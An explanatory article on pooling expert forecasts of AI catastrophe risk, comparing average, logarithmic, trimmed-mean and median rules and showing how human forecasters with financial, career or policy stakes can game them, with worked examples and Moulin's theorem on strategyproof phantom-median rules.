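# Strategyproof pooling of AI risk forecasts from people with a stake in the result

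## What is pooled, and what stakes do the forecasters have?

Forecast pooling, also known as opinion pooling or belief aggregation, combines several people's probability estimates into one. Researchers use it for AI risk because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. They ask a panel of experts how likely a catastrophe is, or when some level of AI will arrive, and publish a single pooled answer. Many of these experts work for AI companies, own shares in them, or campaign on how governments should regulate them. They may gain or lose depending on the pooled answer, which gives them a reason to misreport their beliefs. A pooling rule is strategyproof, roughly, if misreporting never helps the person who does it.

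Public estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In May and June 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey run by a research nonprofit, asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave 5% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that three months later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Extinction is a narrower event than the one in the survey, and a decade is shorter than the time to 2050, so Hubinger's number would have to be lower than the median expert's if the two agreed.

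### What a panel reports, and who reads it

Some panel questions have a yes or no answer, such as whether a particular catastrophe will happen by 2050, and each forecaster gives one probability. Questions about dates call for a probability distribution, which forecasters usually state as a few points. In spring 2026 LEAP asked when most of its panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined roughly as a commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of their labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% by those three years. The figures are approximate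 because the median of a product need not be the product of the medians. A forecast of dates is in effect a set of yes/no forecasts, one for each year.

Pooled forecasts are intended for policymakers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe recruiting 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work, aiming for the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Journalists use group figures too. Fortune (2026), covering a resignation at Anthropic that September, set Hubinger's estimate beside the 5% that the typical respondent gave in a 2022 survey by the research project AI Impacts. A forecaster has a stake in the figure if they expect somebody to act on it.

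### Four ways to pool

Suppose a panel of five forecasters, A to E, believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe by some fixed date is 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% respectively, and that all five report honestly. Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the reports, and let $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$ be the same reports in ascending order.

The average, or linear pool, is the arithmetic mean:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{1+2+5+10+30}{5} = 9.6\%$$

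Forecaster E alone supplies 6 of those 9.6 points.

The median is the middle report, $p_{((n+1)/2)}$ when $n$ is odd, which here is C's 5%. When $n$ is even, the usual convention is to take the midpoint of the two middle reports. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) interpret the median democratically, as the one value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. LEAP publishes medians for most questions, but it uses averages where each expert divides 100% among several scenarios, because medians of such shares need not add up to 100%.

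The trimmed mean drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} p_{(i)} = \frac{2+5+10}{3} \approx 5.7\% \quad \text{for } k=1$$

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales so that "yes" and "no" add up to 100%. For a yes/no event with equal weights, the result is

$$\frac{\prod_i p_i^{1/n}}{\prod_i p_i^{1/n} + \prod_i (1-p_i)^{1/n}}$$

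This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds $p_i/(1-p_i)$ and converting it back to a probability. The five odds are about 0.010, 0.020, 0.053, 0.111 and 0.429. Their geometric mean is 0.0553, which is a probability of 5.2%.

Even if every forecaster reports honestly, the published figure could be 5% or nearly twice that, depending on the pooling rule. Much of the difference comes from the scale used for averaging. Dietrich and List point out that averaging means little when the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale is arbitrary, as with the severity of earthquakes. The logarithmic pool averages forecasts on the scale of log odds, where the step from 1% to 2% is nearly as large as the step from 5% to 10%. The median is 5% on either scale.

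The logarithmic pool has another advantage, called external Bayesianity, which *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) lists among its properties. It gives the same result whether shared evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose the whole panel learns of evidence that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, so each forecaster's odds should triple. The logarithmic pool rises to 14.2% whether the organizers update the five forecasts before pooling them or update the pooled forecast. The average gives 20.7% if they update first and 24.2% if they pool first.

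### What the forecasters stand to gain or lose

Money is the easiest stake to measure. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At that price its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its stock, or roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings, so more than half of it stayed tied to the share price for longer.

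A shareholder has a reason to prefer a low pooled forecast. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's warning in its S-1 filing that its models might develop too fast for its safety measures, and that the resulting "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" could hurt the business. A shareholder who expects an alarming forecast to bring regulation closer would rather not see one published. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought that the company was trying to sound normal and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

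But the filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and its risk section is 69,800 words long, against 15,600 for Meta's, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A financial stake can also push a risk estimate up, since a technology that might end the world sounds like a powerful one to own. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's statement for "fear marketing" ahead of the listing, but doubted this because prominent researchers had been giving similar numbers for years.

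Salaries and grants work in the same two directions. A researcher whose institute depends on grants for reducing AI risk does better when the risk looks large, and someone who sells AI systems does better when it looks manageable. Funding can reach the organizers as well. Murphy and colleagues disclosed in November 2025 that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, had helped to pay for LEAP. Their main result, that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, was not alarmist.

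Career and reputational stakes are harder to measure. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible" while voicing fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right (and this is one insider's word about his colleagues), reputation pushes public estimates down. It can also push them up, because a public warning can attract wide attention. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Fortune (2026) described a media tour that began the same day. But Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that he had given up his job over the issue,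 so his case is poor evidence that people raise their numbers for the attention.

Forecasters also have policies they would like to see adopted, which gives them a stake in the result even if they own no shares. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, Fortune reported. A signatory on a risk panel would find a high group forecast useful, while an opponent of Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 proposal to ban superintelligence would prefer a low one.

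Finally, the outcome affects forecasters personally. A catastrophe on the scale that LEAP asks about could kill them or their children, which gives them a reason to want caution and therefore a high figure. But in LEAP's next survey, later in 2026, respondents forecast that rapid AI progress could raise life expectancy by 10 years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). A forecaster who is old or ill might accept a good deal of risk for that, and would not welcome a figure that slowed AI progress.

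### Wanting the truth published, and wanting something else

A stake gives a forecaster a target, the group figure they would most like to see published. A target can arise in two ways, and a pooling rule that works for one may fail for the other.

Some forecasters only want the group figure to match their own belief. Forecaster B believes the risk is 2%, owns no shares and expects the average to be 9.6%. B thinks that figure would mislead governments, so B reports less than 2% for what B takes to be everyone's good. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) models this situation. Its agents want the same outcomes and have the same attitude to risk, but their disagreement about the probabilities is enough to make misreporting a problem.

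Other forecasters have a target that has little to do with what they believe. Forecaster D believes 10% but holds stock options and wants newspapers to report 1%. The 2024 paper contrasts its setting with work by Bahel and Sprumont, in which people differ in both their beliefs and their preferences over outcomes. According to Murphy and colleagues, one of the standing difficulties of AI surveys is that respondents may use a forecasting question to express their preferences instead of their beliefs.

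B and D both report strategically, choosing their numbers to move the group figure. Sincere bias and selection can produce the same numbers without that intention. With sincere bias, an employee with $44 million in company stock may come to believe that the risk is small, or a person who has spent ten years warning about AI may come to believe that it is large, and each reports that belief honestly. Selection occurs when the people who join a panel differ from those who stay away. LEAP's recruiters listed 1,640 industry professionals, of whom 57 (about 3.5%) took part, and 881 policy specialists, of whom 96 (about 11%) did. The organizers reweighted the answers to match their original lists and found that their headline conclusions held. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics they could observe, which do not include worry about AI. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by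 Müller and Bostrom in which specialists in theoretical AI were both more likely to respond and more likely to be concerned.

So E's 30% might be an honest estimate, the result of a bias E is unaware of, or an inflated version of a private estimate of 12%. Nobody can tell which from the number alone. Knowing E's stakes helps less than one might expect, because most stakes can push a forecast in either direction. A pooling rule can at best remove the reward for strategic reports. Even a perfectly strategyproof rule doesn't correct sincere bias or selection, because both can distort the result when everyone reports honestly.

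### Strategyproof and single-peaked

Let $F$ be a pooling rule, $t_i$ the target of forecaster $i$, and $r_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else. The rule is strategyproof if, for every forecaster, every possible target, every set of reports from the others and every alternative report $r_i$,

$$|F(t_i, r_{-i}) - t_i| \le |F(r_i, r_{-i}) - t_i|$$

A pooling rule is strategyproof if no forecaster can bring the group figure closer to their target by reporting something other than that target, even if they know every other report in advance.

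The definition assumes that forecasters care about distance from their target. Economists call the general form of this assumption single-peaked preferences, which means that a forecaster likes the group figure less the further it moves from the target in either direction. Someone with a target of 5% prefers 4% to 3%, and 8% to 12%. They might prefer 3% to 8% or the reverse, because people may mind overshoots and undershoots differently. For forecasters who do, "closer" in the definition has to mean "to a figure they like better".

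The assumption is reasonable for most of the stakes above, but it can fail. A campaigner might think that a frightening figure would produce a treaty, a negligible one would at least end the argument, and a middling one would produce bad regulation. This person's least favorite figure lies between two that they would accept. When the forecast is a distribution over dates, the assumption also requires a definition of distance between distributions. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) needs such a measure to state its theorem, and it uses the one under which the logarithmic pool is the natural average.

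A strategyproof rule gives people a reason to report their targets honestly, but not necessarily their beliefs. B's target is the same as B's belief, so B reports 2% and the panel learns what B thinks. D reports 1%, the figure D would like to see, so the panel never learns that D believes 10%. The rule only ensures that D gains nothing by reporting zero instead.

A rule can be strategyproof without being good. A dictatorial rule, which always publishes the same forecaster's report, is strategyproof because that forecaster gets their target by reporting it and nobody else's report has any effect. On the invented panel, a rule that always published E's report would put the risk at 30%.

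## How far can one forecaster move an average, a trimmed mean or a logarithmic pool?

Under a dictatorial rule, one forecaster controls the group figure. The average, the trimmed mean and the logarithmic pool divide that control among the panel in different ways. On the invented panel, forecasters A to E believe the risk is 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. If four of them report those numbers and the other may report anything, simple arithmetic shows how far the other can move the group figure.

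### The influence of a single report

When one forecaster on a panel of $n$ changes a report from $p$ to $r$, the average moves by $(r-p)/n$. With five people, each percentage point added to a report raises the average by a fifth of a point. The reports of D's four colleagues add up to 38 points, so by reporting between 0% and 100%, D can put the average anywhere from 38/5 = 7.6% to 138/5 = 27.6%.

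For a rare event, the average has much more room to rise than to fall. A forecaster who believes 1% can raise an average of five reports by 19.8 points but can lower it by only 0.2. On this panel, only E could lower the average substantially, because E's report accounts for most of it. If E reported zero, the average would fall from 9.6% to 3.6%.

For the trimmed mean, let $q_{(1)} \le \dots \le q_{(n-1)}$ be the other forecasters' reports in ascending order. A report of $r$ then gives

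$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\left(\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k-1} q_{(j)} + \min\{\max\{r,\,q_{(k)}\},\,q_{(n-k)}\}\right)$$

In a trimmed mean, a forecaster's report counts in full while it lies between $q_{(k)}$ and $q_{(n-k)}$, and moving it past either bound has no further effect. With one report dropped at each end, D's report counts in full between A's 1% and E's 30%, so D can move the trimmed mean anywhere from 2.7% to 12.3%. This range is narrower than the average allows, but while D's report is between 1% and 30%, each point of it moves the trimmed mean by a third of a point, because only three reports are averaged.

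The logarithmic pool multiplies odds, so one person's change of report multiplies the pooled odds by a fixed factor. If the pooled figure was $F$ and becomes $F'$,

$$\frac{F'}{1-F'} = \frac{F}{1-F}\left(\frac{r/(1-r)}{p/(1-p)}\right)^{1/n}$$

If D reports 99% instead of 10%, D's odds rise from 1/9 to 99, a factor of 891. The fifth root of 891 is 3.89, so the pooled odds rise from 0.0553 to 0.215, a probability of 17.7%. If A reports 0.0001% (one in a million) instead of 1%, A's odds fall by a factor of about 10,100. The fifth root of that is 6.3, so the pooled probability falls to 0.9%.

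| Reports | Average | Trimmed mean | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 9.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| D reports 99%, not 10% | 27.4% | 12.3% | 17.7% |
| A reports 0.0001%, not 1% | 9.4% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| A reports 0%, not 1% | 9.4% | 5.7% | 0% |

One forecaster can easily raise an average of small probabilities but can hardly lower it. They can easily move a logarithmic pool in either direction, and the logarithmic pool is sometimes easier to inflate than the average. If D reported 99.99%, the logarithmic pool would rise to 35%, which is higher than D could push the average even by reporting 100%.

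A logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasts, so a single report of zero makes the group figure zero whatever the others report. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and counts the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the average. That is reasonable if the members of a group are choosing what to do and each has something they cannot accept. On a risk panel, though, one shareholder could set the published risk to zero. If one forecaster reported zero and another reported 100%, the formula would divide zero by zero and give no group figure.

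The logarithmic pool's sensitivity to small probabilities is also the main argument for using it, since someone who honestly forecasts 0.1% probably knows something. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), forecasts of 0.1% and 50% pool to about 3%, while their average is 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this sensitivity may be why the logarithmic pool has typically beaten the average on real forecasts. But a dishonest forecast of 0.1% moves the pool just as far as an honest one.

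A larger panel dilutes each forecaster's influence, but the amount depends on the pooling rule. Suppose that 100 forecasters all believe 1%, and one of them reports 99% while the rest report 1%. The average nearly doubles, to 1.98%, while the logarithmic pool rises only to 1.1%. To double the logarithmic pool, that forecaster would have to report a probability within about 3 parts in $10^{29}$ of 100%. But a single report of 0% makes the logarithmic pool zero, however large the panel is.

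### What a forecaster with a target would report

Most people want the group figure to land on a target somewhere between the extremes, and their best report is the one that brings the figure closest to it. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) builds its analysis of the average on a simple rule for finding that report. With equal weights, a forecaster with target $t$ in a group of $n$ should report $nt$ minus the sum of the other reports, or the nearest possible number if that lies outside the scale. If D's target is 10%, the same as D's belief, D should report 5 × 10 − 38 = 12%, which brings the average to exactly 10%.

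D has to misreport by more to get the same 10% from the other two pools. Under the trimmed mean, D has to report 23%, because the rule drops A's 1% and E's 30%, and (2 + 5 + 23)/3 = 10%. Under the logarithmic pool, D has to report 78%.

So trimming doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention that skating competitions trim judges' scores, and they describe trimming as a patch that practitioners apply to the average when the stakes are high. Trimming does block the crudest manipulation. If E reports 100% instead of 30%, the result doesn't change, because the rule drops E's report either way. The forecasters who can still gain from lying are those whose reports the rule keeps, and their lies are small enough to look sincere. C, who wants 5%, can report 3% and get exactly 5%. An organizer looking for outliers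 would not flag C's 3% or D's 23%.

All three pools fail a quick test of strategyproofness. Dietrich and List prove that a pooling rule can be strategyproof only if the group figure stays the same when a forecaster changes their report to match it. When everyone on the panel reports honestly, the trimmed mean is 5.7%. If D then changes from 10% to 5.7%, the trimmed mean falls to 4.2%. This leaves room for manipulation. If D's target had been 5.7% from the start, an honest report would have produced 4.2%, while a report of 10% would have produced 5.7%. The other two pools also move when D switches to the group figure, the average from 9.6% to 9.5% and the logarithmic pool from 5.2% to 4.6%.

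External Bayesianity, the property that updating and pooling give the same result in either order, doesn't protect against strategic reports either. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* proves that, with three or more outcomes, no pool can be strategyproof if it has this property, varies continuously with the reports and treats forecasters alike.

### When everybody reports strategically

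If D can work out a misreport that benefits them, so can the other forecasters, and each one's best report depends on what the others report. Economists look for an equilibrium, a set of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own.

Suppose the five take turns, each seeing the current reports and choosing the one that brings the average closest to their own forecast. A, B and C all find the average too high and drop to zero, which lowers it to 8%. D, who wants 10%, reports 20% to raise it to 10%. E, who wants 30%, reports 100%, which raises it to 24%. D now finds the average too high and drops to zero, which lowers it to 20%. Nobody can then improve on their report, because E wants a higher average but is already at 100%, and the other four want a lower one but are already at zero.

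The average of the honest reports was 9.6%, and the average of the strategic reports is more than twice that. A reader of the raw reports would think the panel had one member who was almost certain of the risk and four who dismissed it, although the five members' actual beliefs lie between 1% and 30%.

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, give the general formula for a yes/no event. With $n$ forecasters and true beliefs $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the equilibrium average is

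$$\text{median}\left(p_1, \dots, p_n, \tfrac{1}{n}, \tfrac{2}{n}, \dots, \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

For the panel the list is 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30, together with 20, 40, 60 and 80. The middle number of the nine is 20%. (The evenly spaced numbers are phantom values, fixed entries that take part in the median as if somebody had reported them.)

The formula follows from a counting argument. Everyone whose target is above the final average raises their report to 100%, and everyone whose target is below it lowers theirs to zero. If $m$ people end up at 100%, the average is $m/n$, and this is stable if exactly $m$ people have targets above $m/n$. On some panels no $m$ satisfies this. Then the average equals one forecaster's target, and that forecaster reports something between zero and 100%. For example, if two forecasters believe 10% and 30%, the first reports zero, the second reports 60%, and the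 average is 30%. Li and colleagues show that in general, if all the targets differ, at most one forecaster reports a figure between zero and 100%, and the average equals that forecaster's target.

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi prove that strategic reports to an average match the bets that the same people would place in a parimutuel pool, if each had the same amount of money and cared only about expected winnings. In a parimutuel pool, the system used at many racetracks, all the bets go into one pot and the winners divide it in proportion to their bets. Suppose each panelist has one dollar. E bets on "yes" and the other four bet on "no", so a fifth of the pot is on "yes" and the implied probability is 20%, the same as the average of their strategic reports. If the catastrophe happens, E collects all $5. E thinks this is 30% likely and so values the bet at $1.50. If it does not happen, the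 others get $1.25 each. D thinks this is 90% likely and so values a "no" bet at about $1.13, compared with $0.50 for a "yes" bet at the same odds.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model behind this result makes strong assumptions. A society uses the group figure to divide a fixed budget between things that would be useful if the event happened and things that would be useful if it did not. Its members have the same tastes and attitude to risk (logarithmic utility) and disagree only about the event's probability. They know each other's beliefs, although the organizer doesn't, and learning what others believe does not change their minds.

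For a yes/no event, the median formula doesn't require shared tastes. Renault and Trannoy had already derived it for voters with any single-peaked preferences, so it works equally well with each forecaster's target in place of their belief. If E believes 2% but wants the published figure to be 30%, the average still ends up at 20%.

The assumption that forecasters know one another's beliefs matters more, since members of a confidential survey would have to guess them. Li and colleagues solve the case where each person knows only their own target and roughly the range of the others'. The best report then rises by $1/w$ points for each point of the target, where $w$ is the forecaster's weight, until it reaches 0% or 100%. On a panel of five with equal weights, if a forecaster expects the other reports to average 10%, their best report is 0% for a target below 8% and 100% for a target above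 28%. In between, it rises five points for each point of the target. The best report gets more extreme as the forecaster's weight falls. If LEAP's panel of 339 experts averaged its forecasts, the range of targets between those two extremes would be only 0.3 of a point wide. According to earlier work summarized in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011), the equilibrium average in a large population is the same whether or not people know each other's targets.

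People could learn the same thing from repeated surveys. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, prove that if forecasters keep choosing best replies in turn, as the panel did above, the process always converges to an equilibrium. Li and colleagues add that forecasters can do this by seeing the others' latest reports, without knowing their targets.

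Recruiting more forecasters doesn't help. In a large panel, the strategic average settles at the value $y$ that equals the share of forecasters whose targets are above $y$. If a thousand people held the panel's five beliefs in equal numbers, the 200 who believed 30% would all report 100%, the other 800 would report 0%, and the average would again be 20%.

Renault and Trannoy also bound the gap between the strategic average and the honest one. If the average target on a large panel is $\mu$, the strategic average lies between $1-\sqrt{1-\mu}$ and $\sqrt{\mu}$. When $\mu$ is 50%, this allows an error of about 21 points in either direction. For rare events the error is smaller in points but can be much larger relative to the honest figure. If $\mu$ is 1%, the strategic average can be as high as 10%. This happens if a tenth of the panel wants a figure of 10% and the rest want zero. The tenth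 all report 100%, and the others already report zero and cannot go lower. Renault and Trannoy's argument implies that the strategic average also exceeds the honest one, though less dramatically, whenever targets become steadily rarer from low to high. Many panels on small risks probably look roughly like this, with many low estimates and a few high ones.

It is less clear whether real people play this way. Renault and Trannoy find some support in a French payroll tax that pays for vocational training. Firms choose which schools receive their money, so each school's share of the total is a weighted average of the shares that firms give it. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one school, which fits the theory, but a small firm might do so just to avoid paperwork. In laboratory experiments, averages have fallen between those predicted for honest and for strategic reporting.

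### Three or more outcomes

Exaggeration is harder to define with three or more outcomes, because a report can overstate one outcome while understating several others. The link with the betting pool still holds, but some other forecast may suit everybody better than the equilibrium, which could not happen in the yes/no case.

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi give an example in which two people misreport their beliefs about three outcomes and both end up worse off by their own beliefs. One believes the probabilities are 50%, 50% and 0%, and the other believes they are 0%, 50% and 50%. Honest reports would average to 25%, 50% and 25%. But each person has a reason to shift weight from the middle outcome to the one the other considers impossible. In equilibrium the first reports 67%, 33% and 0%, the second reports 0%, 33% and 67%, and the average is a third for each outcome. Under either person's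 beliefs, expected logarithmic utility is −1.04 for the honest average and −1.10 for the equilibrium.

LEAP's scenario questions are of this kind, and LEAP averages the answers. The example shows that strategic reports on such a question can leave everyone worse off, including the people who made them. It doesn't show that any of LEAP's experts misreport.

### Limits on extreme reports

Strategic forecasters report the ends of the scale, so an organizer could narrow the range of forecasts it accepts. Some tax systems set similar limits. In Spain, taxpayers can direct a share of their income tax to the Catholic Church or to charities, but only up to a fixed ceiling. Renault and Trannoy suggest such limits when the average target is near one end of the scale, because voters with targets in the middle can then exaggerate much further than the rest, which gives them too much power.

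Suppose the organizers average the reports but accept nothing above 50%. The phantom values shrink in proportion, to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the panel's equilibrium falls from 20% to 10%. With a ceiling of 10% it falls to 5%, but E can then no longer honestly report 30%, and even if the entire panel believed 30%, the published figure would be 10%. Renault and Trannoy regard this as a serious drawback, because limiting votes can rule out a result that everyone wants. It would be a serious problem for AI risk forecasts, since some forecasters sincerely hold beliefs well above any ceiling low enough to help much.

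The logarithmic pool needs limits on reports because a single report of zero can force the pooled forecast to zero. Yamamura (2008) proves a theorem in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes* that we can use to find the pool's equilibrium under such limits. The theorem applies to any continuous rule that treats voters alike, can reach every result on the scale and always rises when a report rises. Under such a rule, strategic voting leads to the median of the combined set of voters' targets and $n-1$ phantom values. The $k$th phantom value is the result the rule would give if $k$ voters reported the upper limit and the rest reported the lower limit.

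For the logarithmic pool with reports between 0.01% and 99.99%, the four phantom values are about 0.4%, 13.7%, 86.3% and 99.6%. The median of these and the panel's beliefs of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% is 10%, which is D's target. At that result, the reports are far from the beliefs: E reports 99.99%, A, B and C report 0.01%, and D has to report 99.94% to get the 10% that D believes.

Nothing about AI picks out 0.01% as the right limit, and other limits give other results:

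| Reports allowed | Phantom values that matter | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 95% | 14.6%, 35.7% | 14.6% |
| 1% to 99% | 6.0%, 28.5% | 10% |
| 0.01% to 99.99% | 0.4%, 13.7% | 10% |
| 0.0001% to 99.9999% | 0.03%, 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.00001% to 99.99999% | 0.006%, 3.8% | 5% |

The beliefs are the same in every row. Any lower limit between about 0.002% and 2.5% gives 10%, but outside that range the questionnaire designer's choice of limit affects the answer.

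The trimmed mean ignores the highest and lowest reports, so it doesn't always rise when a report rises. For rules like this, Yamamura shows that the median formula still gives the panel's final figure if forecasters can talk to each other and act together. The phantom values are then 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, and the panel ends up at 10%, with D reporting 30%. Without such coordination there are many other equilibria, some of them absurd. For example, if all five reported 70%, no forecaster could bring the figure down alone, because the rule would drop any single report that differed.

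In the table for the logarithmic pool, the result stops changing once the limits are wide enough. By then, two of the phantom values are close to 0% and the other two are close to 100%, so they cancel out and the result is C's 5%, the median of the five beliefs.

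## Does taking the median stop strategic reporting?

When forecasters report strategically to a logarithmic pool with wide enough limits, the group figure ends up at the median of their targets. Organizers can get the same figure without strategic reporting by publishing the median of the reports. On the invented panel, the median is C's 5%. If D reports 99% instead of 10%, the median stays at 5%, while the average nearly triples. The median also stays at 5% if A reports zero or if E reports 100%.

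### Why one forecaster cannot game a median

The proof only requires counting. Suppose a panel has an odd number $n$ of forecasters, one of whom has the target $t$ and reports it honestly, and the resulting median is $m$.

If $m = t$, the forecaster already has the best possible result. Suppose $m$ is above $t$. Because $n$ is odd, at least $(n+1)/2$ of the reports are at or above $m$, and the forecaster's own report is not one of them. These reports are a majority and stay the same whatever the forecaster reports, so the median cannot fall below $m$. A different report can only leave the median at $m$ or move it further from $t$, and a forecaster with single-peaked preferences likes neither result better than the honest one. If $m$ is below $t$, the same argument works with the directions reversed.

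A forecaster can still move the median, but only between the two middle reports of the others. D's colleagues report 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%, so D can put the median anywhere from 2% to 5%. D wants 10%, and an honest report already puts the median at 5%, the closest D can get. C can put the median anywhere from 2% to 10%, but C wants 5% and gets it by reporting 5%.

Teaming up doesn't help either. Once everyone is reporting their target, the median rises only if somebody whose target is at or below it switches to reporting something above it. That would move the median away from that person's own target, so they would have no reason to do it unless the others paid them.

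The proof shows that an honest report is never worse than a dishonest one, but it is often no better. The result is 5% whether A reports 0%, 1% or 4%. The median also allows the trimmed mean's absurd equilibria, such as all five reporting 70%.

### Moulin's theorem

The median is not the only rule with this property. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out what all the others look like, provided that they treat forecasters alike (economists call such rules anonymous). As Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, restate his theorem, an anonymous rule for pooling numbers on a line is strategyproof for single-peaked forecasters if and only if there are $n+1$ fixed phantom values $\alpha_0 \le \dots \le \alpha_n$ such that

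$$F(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \text{median}(p_1,\dots,p_n,\alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_n)$$

The counting proof still holds with phantom values, because they never change and $n$ reports plus $n+1$ phantoms always make an odd number.

It is harder to show that no other rule is strategyproof. Suppose a strategyproof rule publishes a figure $x$ that no forecaster reported. Anyone who reported more than $x$ could have reported any other number above $x$ without changing the result, because otherwise somebody with a target above $x$ could gain by lying. So we can move every report above $x$ up to 100%, one at a time, and every report below $x$ down to zero, and the rule will still publish $x$. The figure therefore depends only on how many reports are on each side of it. With $n$ forecasters there are $n+1$ possible counts, which give the $n+1$ phantom values. Unlike the average, a strategyproof rule always publishes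 either somebody's report or one of these fixed numbers.

Most organizers would also want a rule that publishes 5% if everybody reports 5%. This forces the lowest phantom to 0% and the highest to 100%. These two cancel out, leaving $n-1$ phantoms for the organizer to choose. (If the organizer may treat forecasters unequally, a more general formula applies, and dictatorial rules are among the results.)

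The choice matters a great deal. Every rule in this table is strategyproof, and the five forecasters report their true beliefs to each of them:

| Four phantom values | What the rule publishes | Group figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | The lowest report | 1% |
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | The median report | 5% |
| 0%, 100%, 100%, 100% | The second-highest report | 10% |
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | The median of reports and evenly spaced phantoms | 20% |
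| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | The highest report | 30% |

An organizer could get any other figure between 1% and 30% by putting all four phantoms there. In effect the organizer has four of the nine votes, and organizers may have stakes too. With the plain median, two of those four votes are at each end of the scale, so they cancel out.

Evenly spaced phantoms are the obvious alternative, and a good argument for them is that they produce the same 20% the panel gets when everyone games the average, but with honest reports. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) connect this rule with proportionality. If some forecasters report 100% and the rest report zero, the group figure is the share who reported 100%. The plain median would give 0% or 100%, whichever the majority chose.

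For rare events, though, proportionality gives a lot of weight to the most worried forecasters. The rule with evenly spaced phantoms publishes the highest figure $y$ for which a share of at least $y$ of the panel reports $y$ or more. Suppose 10 forecasters out of 100 report 10% and the other 90 report 0.1%. The average is about 1.1% and the median is 0.1%, but the rule publishes 10%, because a tenth of the panel reports that figure. On a panel of five whose reports are all below 20%, it publishes the highest report.

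### Targets are not beliefs

Under Moulin's theorem, people can safely report the result they want, which may differ from what they believe. Laraki and Varloot describe the safe report as the expert's preferred output. They want to pool expert forecasts in cases where experts can't be paid for accuracy because the event is far off or would be catastrophic.

Suppose C believes 5% but wants 30% published, perhaps to get a treaty signed. If C reports 30%, the reports become 1%, 2%, 10%, 30% and 30%, and the median rises to 10%. C can't push it higher because D honestly reports 10%. In the other direction, if C reports honestly but D's stock options lead D to report 1%, the median falls from 5% to 2%. The median limits how far C and D can move the published figure, but either can still move it away from the honest median of 5%.

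The cap on how far one person can move the median can also be loose. The median moves only as far as the next report, but on a small or divided panel that report can be a long way off. D's best lie lowers the median by three fifths. With the average, D's best lie would be to report zero, which lowers the group figure by only a fifth, from 9.6% to 7.6%. The gap can be much larger on a divided panel. Suppose that 51 forecasters report 0.1% and 50 report 20%. The median is 0.1%, but if one person in the larger group switches to 20%, the median becomes 20%. The average would move by only 0.2 points.

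Several people with the same stake can also move the median to the value they want when one of them alone could not. If B and C both want 30% and report it, E's honest 30% makes three reports of 30%, so the median is 30%.

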